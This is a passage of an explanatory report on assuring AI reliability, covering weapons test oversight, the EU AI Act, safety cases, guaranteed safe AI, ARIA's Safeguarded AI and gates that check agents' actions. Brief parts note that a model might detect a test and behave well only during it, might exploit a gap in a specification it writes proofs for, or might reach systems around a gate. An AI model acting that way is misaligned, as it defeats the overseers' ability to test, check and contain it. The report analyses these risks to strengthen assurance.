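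The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation oversees such tests. Congress created it in 1983 to assess weapons independently of the military services that buy them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its staff cut from 94 to about 45 and ended its contractor support. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. Critics in Congress warned that the cut would weaken independent oversight.

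The services still run their own tests, but the cut leaves fewer people to question whether a test was realistic or whether a programme office has drawn too favourable a conclusion. The Navy's disagreement with four of its own sailors over the safety of the 2025 drone-boat trial shows why such questions matter.

The UK's main policy is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers AI from planning to disposal and makes named senior officers responsible for how AI is used. British military equipment also generally needs a safety case. After the Nimrod Review, the ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority to regulate military flying independently of the people who operate and buy the aircraft.

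### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. They must also make systems resilient to faults and errors, possibly with backups, and protect them against attacks such as poisoned training data and adversarial examples. The article sets no numerical thresholds, and technical standards are supposed to supply much of the detail.

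The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems cover safety components used in running electricity supplies. Civil aircraft come under aviation law, so EASA has to write the requirements into its own rules. EASA says this is the purpose of NPA 2025-07. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes.

The European Union has also postponed these duties, partly because the standards were not ready. The duties were due to apply from August 2026 to systems in listed areas of use, including electricity supply, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The delay gives the standards bodies time to define "appropriate" levels, but systems can enter service in the meantime without meeting Article 15.

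### Why an approval goes out of date

An approval is based on evidence about a particular model in particular conditions. If the airport retrains its tractor's network, the old robustness proof applies only to the old weights. Engineers may be able to repeat the proof overnight, but repeating the 6,000 test approaches takes 30 days if the tractor makes 200 suitable approaches a day. An airport that retrained the network every month would never finish testing one version before it had the next.

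A new camera can have the same effect even if the weights don't change. If it renders red slightly darker, many pixels may change by more than the two grey levels that the proof covers. Under EASA's guidance, a change to the hardware or software that runs the model also requires an analysis of which objectives to reassess, so the earlier approval does not carry over automatically.

Regulators have reasonably clear rules for changes that a developer makes. Directive 3000.09 requires further testing after a weapon changes, including when machine learning alters how it operates. Under the AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. The FDA's change plans are similar. Approving changes in advance saves time, but each update is another chance for a bad version to pass its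 test, so the protocol has to account for repeated testing.

A change in a system's patient population or operating environment is harder to regulate than a change to the system itself, because nobody submits it for approval. A hospital can open a transplant unit without modifying its sepsis model, and an airport can put up signs in a new style without modifying its autonomous tractor. A change control plan does not help if the manufacturer never learns that the patients have changed. After approval, someone has to measure whether the relevant assumption still holds and have the authority to restrict or stop the system's use.

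### Continuously updated cases

*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposes connecting a safety case to data from the system in service. Each important claim or assumption would have a measurement, a threshold and a rule for what happens when the measurement crosses the threshold.

The tractor could use its position and a map of the signs to count how many it misses. Suppose it misses 12 in the next 6,000 approaches. If the true rate were one in 2,000, 12 or more misses would occur less than once in 10,000 such periods. The program would mark the first sub-claim as unsupported, and the airport would put a driver back in the tractor until engineers found the cause.

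*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of ways to monitor and audit machine learning in service. Some software teams have built systems in which engineers write safety and legal requirements as rules that a program can check. The program blocks the release of a new model if it misses a safety threshold or lacks a record of its training data. It also stores the results as evidence for an auditor.

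Evidence that these designs work in practice is limited. Many studies propose an architecture or a prototype, but fewer test one in realistic production over a long period. Nirujan and colleagues found that most mechanisms handle isolated parts of the problem, such as detecting a change in the data, without connecting it to a responsible person and a decision. Their review covers responsible AI in general, not only assurance cases. Selecting the studies also involved a lot of judgement. The two screeners' initial agreement at the full-text stage was 0.28, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

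Konrad and colleagues propose a stricter rule for approval. A system would need a defined use, outputs that someone can check, monitoring, a responsible organisation, a way for affected people to challenge decisions, and conditions for withdrawal. Failing any one requirement would block its use, however well it met the others. They rate current US regulation of medical AI as low on monitoring, so applying the rule strictly could block many devices that doctors already use. Their ratings are illustrative, and they have not tested whether the rule would reduce harm.

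Continuous updating also covers only what someone has chosen to measure. The tractor's sign count would reveal a dirty lens if the dirt made the camera miss signs, but it would not show whether the scanner fails in the same rain as the camera. Engineers would still need to look for new counter-arguments themselves, perhaps starting with incident reports and drivers' complaints.

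## General-purpose models without a complete specification

An airport can state what its baggage tractor has to do and where, but a company that releases a large language model, a neural network trained to continue text, cannot do the same for its model, because people will ask it for legal advice, computer code and help with a sick child. Developers also build agents, which use a language model to plan and then act through tools such as web browsers, payment systems or robots. General-purpose models and agents make all four premises of the argument from a proof to a reliable system harder to support.

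The first difficulty is writing the specification. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) considers a requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on facts outside the conversation. Aspirin is fine for most people with a headache but can be dangerous for someone with a stomach ulcer. The developer could instead require that the model never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but checking this would mean extracting beliefs from the network's weights, which is hard to do reliably. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

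The size and frequent updates of general-purpose models undermine the second premise. The largest network in the 2026 verification competition had 138 million parameters, and some published language models have more than a thousand times as many. Even if a verifier could prove a property of one of these models, the proof would apply only to a single set of weights, which the developer may replace within months.

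A language model has an almost unlimited number of possible inputs. A vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different messages of 100 fragments. Dalrymple and colleagues note that ChatGPT went through months of evaluation before its release, and that users found ways around its safeguards within a day. A certified radius is little help with text, because a large change can preserve the meaning, while a small one can reverse it or turn "give 5 mg" into "give 50 mg".

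The fourth premise fails most visibly in agents, because the harm depends on the tools and people around the model. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) concludes that applying formal verification directly to foundation models raises severe problems of scale and specification. It recommends proving properties of the interfaces around the model instead, and using the model as an assistant whose work other programs check.

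### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more ambitious solution, which they call guaranteed safe AI. It has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of a violation, showing that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

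One example is an AI that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The specification requires it to reject sequences that someone could use to make a pathogen or a toxin. The world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease. For each sequence the AI accepts, the verifier must show that the risk stays below a set limit.

The verifier can check each output without analysing the network that produced it, so the network's size matters much less. Runtime assurance avoids verifying large networks in a similar way. The difficulty then lies in the world model and the specification.

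The proposal ranks versions of each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. World models range from a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, through models that experts have fully audited, to models proved to be faithful simplifications of the laws of physics. Only verifiers that give a quantified bound or a proof rank high enough for a strong guarantee. Ordinary testing ranks lower, partly because a model might detect a test and behave well only during it.

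Dalrymple and colleagues also make an economic argument. Developers have to repeat thorough tests for every new model, and they may cut corners to save money. A good specification and verifier would be expensive to build but much cheaper to reuse.

### Whether anyone can build the world model

The obvious objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies.

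They first point out that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a plan is proved safe for n steps. The plan is then safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at one in 1,000, this is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000 steps. The calculation is correct, but someone has to justify the value of ε. By the 3/p rule, supporting a value of one in a million takes about three million independent steps under the conditions the AI will meet, with the model right at every step.

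Their second reply is that an AI can threaten humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This argument is weaker than it looks because an AI needs accurate predictions along only one path to cause harm, while a safety proof has to cover every path the AI might take. The AI's predictions may also be encoded in billions of weights that nobody can audit.

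The third reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. This is the strongest of the three, because an engineer or a regulator can challenge a written assumption. But different methods need different assumptions. Applying the results of the Swedish mammography trial requires assuming that future patients will resemble those in the trial, but it does not require a mathematical model of how tumours grow.

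A related objection is that a proof cannot cover what the model omits. The definition of guaranteed safe AI requires the world model to include every future effect that matters to the specification, and to err on the side of caution where feasible. If biologists have not yet discovered that a certain protein is toxic, the DNA screener could accept its sequence even though the proof is valid. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that determining whether a molecule is toxic would require facts about human cells, even with a perfect model of physics.

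The proposed remedy is to compare the model's predictions with observations while the AI is running. If the two diverge, a trusted backup takes over. Operators can also approve the AI for a limited time, so that the proof has to cover a shorter period. This works well for errors that show up early in something the operators measure, such as a reactor's temperature, but the first sign of an unknown toxin could be a poisoned patient.

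Human behaviour is especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that any model of it could be both understandable and highly accurate, so they suggest listing a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for all of them. Suppose a chatbot recommends two painkiller tablets. If the set includes a person who takes twenty, no proof will succeed, which can rule out useful advice. Leaving that person out weakens the guarantee, because it no longer covers anyone who takes twenty.

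Developers writing a specification can replace "harm" with something easier to measure, such as the number of complaints, but a capable system may find ways to reduce complaints without reducing harm. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the system should do, and that better AI could help people write and criticise such statements.

Other researchers hope that agents can learn suitable world models. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for models that agents refine through experience and that people can analyse formally. It cites research in which a learned model's error could be measured, which would help justify a value of ε. However, it presents such models as a vision for future agents. A measured error also applies only to the conditions of the measurement.

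Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026) reports that Dalrymple himself has since told the Guardian that a complete guarantee of reliability may not arrive in time. He thought the most realistic course was technical work to control AI and limit the damage.

### What Safeguarded AI has delivered

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to put these ideas into practice, with Dalrymple as its director. The original 2024 plan was to build "gatekeepers" that would let AI act in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials only with a mathematical guarantee. ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

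ARIA has since abandoned much of this plan. In November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million award for a non-profit to develop the machine-learning part. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected ordinary frontier models (the most capable available) to have many of the necessary capabilities soon. ARIA redirected the money to tools for mathematical modelling and proof.

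ARIA then dropped the second phase of its work on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann replaced him as director. In May 2026 Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis, added that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

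Most of the completed work that ARIA describes is preparation. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and identified promising AI applications. It is now working with companies to build and test these applications. Other teams are developing the open-source toolkit.

A call for cybersecurity projects closed on 1 July 2026. A later edition of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* did not yet name the winners but invited further proposals for software components with machine-checked proofs. Funded teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate red team will attack each component. None of these accounts describes a verified AI system operating in a power grid, hospital or other service, so the programme, which is due to end in late 2027, cannot yet show whether such guarantees reduce failures.

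ARIA changed course because of the speed of AI progress and the politics of gatekeepers. It does not report that the approach failed a technical test, so the change doesn't refute guaranteed safe AI, but the programme will now probably not test the most ambitious version.

The new focus has a better record. In HACMS, an earlier DARPA programme, formally verified components such as seL4, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by red teams on real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter. These components were conventional software with precise specifications, and larger programs of this kind have historically taken much more effort to prove correct. Ammann hopes AI will reduce this effort.

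### Proving the code an agent writes

An agent that writes a program can also write a proof that the program meets its specification, and a separate program can check the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a checker may need only a few hundred lines of code. Nobody has to trust the agent, because the checker rejects a faulty proof whether the agent made a mistake or tried to deceive.

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes a team of language-model agents that proved all 4,257 lemmas (small theorems used in larger ones) in four core modules of Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs that do several things at once. One agent drafted a proof of each lemma, and another repaired it using the proof checker's error messages. The work took about 380 hours, or roughly five minutes per lemma, and no person intervened after the start. Iris is a public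 project, so the models may have seen existing proofs during training. That would not make the new proofs less valid, but the agents might do worse on unfamiliar software.

The agents also started with lemmas that people had already stated. In a new project, someone has to write the specification. If it only requires a sorting program to return a list in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. An agent trying to produce a proof could exploit such a gap, especially if it also writes the specification. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend mainly on specifications and assumptions, and part of ARIA's programme concerns tools to help people review them.

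Translating an old program into a safer programming language avoids some of this difficulty, because the old program serves as the specification. But an exact translation preserves the old program's mistakes, so Dalrymple and colleagues would also require the new program to be free of certain kinds of security flaw.

A proof about code depends on the checker, the compiler and the hardware working correctly. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. The proof also covers only the program, not the agent's decision to run it, so an agent can write flawless code for bank transfers and then send money to the wrong person.

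### Proving a gate that limits an agent's actions

A gate is a program that examines each action an agent proposes and blocks any that break a rule. For example, a shop might require its agent to check a customer's identity before paying a refund. Engineers can prove that the gate never approves a refund without a completed check, whatever the language model writes.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviews several gates. Agent-C enforces rules about the order of actions, with perfect compliance in tests on retail and airline tasks. AgentSpec prevented unsafe actions in more than 90% of cases involving agents that write code. VeriGuard, which verifies its policies in advance and then monitors the agent, reduced the success rate of attacks to nearly zero. These are benchmark results, and the rules cover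 only what the people who wrote them thought to prohibit. For example, a gate that enforces the identity check would still let the shop's agent refund a genuine customer who was not owed anything.

The guarantee also assumes that the agent can act only through the gate. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the agent has found another password for the payment system, the proof alone cannot support a failure probability below that. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that tests assumed to be isolated had been misconfigured and had let its models reach real organisations.

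*Proof of Execution* (2026) deals with this by including such assumptions in the calculation. It produces a checkable record of an agent's actions, and its bound on error has separate terms for a few ways the deployment could break the proof's assumptions, such as an incomplete record. To support the assumption that the record is complete, the paper recommends giving only one component, the effector, the credentials needed to act. An engineer can then audit who holds the credentials, which is much easier than predicting what a language model will do, though the audit still has to find every credential.

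### Layered probabilistic contracts

Bensalem and colleagues argue that a single gate is not enough, because some dangers become visible only after an agent starts to act. In their example, a caregiver asks a care-home robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18, check on the residents and bring water if needed. Three layers of checks use information that becomes available at different times.

| Layer | When it checks | Example | What it should guarantee |
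|---|---|---|---|
| User | Before the robot observes its surroundings | Rejects a route through a bathroom with the cameras on | The plan follows the request and the rules |
| Operational | After the robot has sensed its surroundings | Blocks the visit to Room 15 during a clinical procedure | The robot acts only in conditions for which it has approval |
| Functional | While the robot is moving | Stops when a resident enters the corridor | The robot does not collide with anyone or push too hard |

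Assume-guarantee contracts link the layers, but unlike those in the power-line example, they hold only with a certain probability. If the layers fail on 1%, 2% and 1% of tasks, the robot is safe on at least 96% of them, however the failures are related. An exact calculation multiplies three probabilities:

P(safe) = P(user layer holds) × P(operational layer holds, given the first) × P(functional layer holds, given both)

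The product of 99%, 98% and 99% is about 96.0%. If the middle value is really 94%, the product falls to 92.1%, so the estimates have to be accurate.

The mathematics proves how the layers' probabilities combine, but the probabilities have to come from observation. Estimating them is harder for language models than for most machines. The same instruction can lead to different plans, and each step depends on earlier ones, so an engineer cannot treat the steps as independent trials. When a developer replaces the model, the contracts can stay the same, but someone has to estimate the probabilities again. Bensalem and colleagues describe their bounds as a target for certification, not yet as usable certificates.

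One of their formulas is also wrong. They add the chances that each pair of layers fails together and present the result as a lower bound on safety, but they ignore the chance that all three fail at once. Suppose all three layers fail on the same 10% of tasks. The robot is then safe on 90% of tasks, but the formula gives 100%. This case matters because several layers may rely on the same language model. The error doesn't affect the simple 96% bound or the multiplication above.

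Unlike a backup system, the robot is safe only if every layer succeeds, so for given failure rates it is safer when the layers fail on the same tasks. If each layer fails on 10% of tasks, the robot is safe on 90% of tasks if the failures always coincide and on about 73% if they are independent. But if engineers expect one layer to catch another's mistakes, shared failures remove that protection.

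The claim that three layers are necessary is persuasive for robots, because no check before departure can establish that a corridor will be empty. It is less persuasive for an agent that only edits documents, which has no movement to control. Bensalem and colleagues derive the claim from three requirements, one for each stage, and accept that a single layer is logically possible under some definitions of certification.

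In one benchmark, none of 16 agents scored above 60% for safety. The agents did much worse on safe behaviour (30.4%) than on safe content (68.4%). This gap fits the argument that checking text is not enough, but other weaknesses could also explain it. Newer agents may do better.

### Medical advice from language models

Even a reliable model can be part of an unreliable system if its users cannot get the right answer from it. An Oxford-led randomised study tested this with about 1,300 people, who read descriptions of medical problems and decided what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used a language model, while a control group used their usual methods.

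The models did well at identifying the relevant conditions when the researchers gave them the descriptions directly, but people who used the same models did no better than the control group. These participants often left out important details and did not always recognise the model's correct suggestions. Many failed to benefit from right answers, which is the reverse of automation bias.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time when it receives a full description and is never right otherwise. If 60% of users give a full description, and 70% of those who receive the right answer act on it, the share who make the right decision with the model's help is

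0.95 × 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 40%

Raising the model's accuracy to 100% would increase this only to 42%. Getting the model to ask better questions would help much more.

The participants were not ill, and people with real symptoms might describe them more or less carefully. Newer models may also ask better questions than the ones in the study. But a test or proof that starts from a complete description of the symptoms cannot show whether these differences matter, because it assumes that users have already given that description, which many in the study failed to do.

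### The dispute over autonomous weapons

Reliability became a public issue in 2026, when Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about how the military could use Anthropic's models. Anthropic refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons, arguing that frontier models were not yet reliable enough. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose and did not accept that a supplier should set the limits.

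The two sides were partly answering different questions. Anthropic's argument about reliability is an empirical claim about current models, which better models or tests could overturn. The Pentagon's argument is about who has the authority to decide, and it could be right even if the models are unreliable. Directive 3000.09 sets no maximum failure rate, so there is no agreed number for "reliable enough".

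DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has expressed a similar concern. In February 2026 it announced CLARA, a programme that aims to combine machine learning with automated logical reasoning. *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026) reports that DARPA officials said the usual approach, adding reasoning tools to a language model, typically produces weak assurance. DARPA was seeking proposals for an alternative, so it had a reason to stress the weaknesses, and its statement was not about any particular weapon.

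The best argument against a general ban by a supplier is that reliability depends on the task. A model might be too unreliable to identify people in a city but good enough to help intercept missiles over open sea, where there are fewer ways to make a fatal mistake. The Patriot shootdowns are a warning about such judgements, because the largely automatic procedure suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were few missiles and many friendly aircraft. Anyone who wanted to use a language model in this way would need to test the whole weapon in its intended conditions, and test it again after each update of the model.

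### Safety cases for frontier models

Researchers have also begun to adapt assurance cases to frontier models, usually under the name "safety cases". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which re-examines the foundations of these cases, cites a template for an "inability argument" about cyberattacks. An inability argument is an argument that a model is not capable enough to cause a certain kind of harm. It needs no complete specification of good behaviour, because a model that cannot write a working attack is safe in that respect whatever people ask it to do.

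The argument that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability stops holding as models improve. Testers may also underestimate a model if they give it poor tools or too little time. Once a model has the ability, the developer has to argue that gates, monitors and access controls will prevent the harm, which relies again on all the assumptions about isolation and detection. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to support such arguments with quantified guarantees and to bear the burden of proof above a certain level of risk.

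In September 2026 OpenAI put forward proposals on safety cases for training. Covering training makes sense because an agent may already use tools at this stage, and a case written just before release would come too late to prevent harm during training. But the model's abilities change throughout the run, so evidence from the first week that it lacks an ability may be out of date by the third. A safety case for training would therefore have to rely more on isolating the model, testing it at intervals and deciding in advance which results would stop the run.
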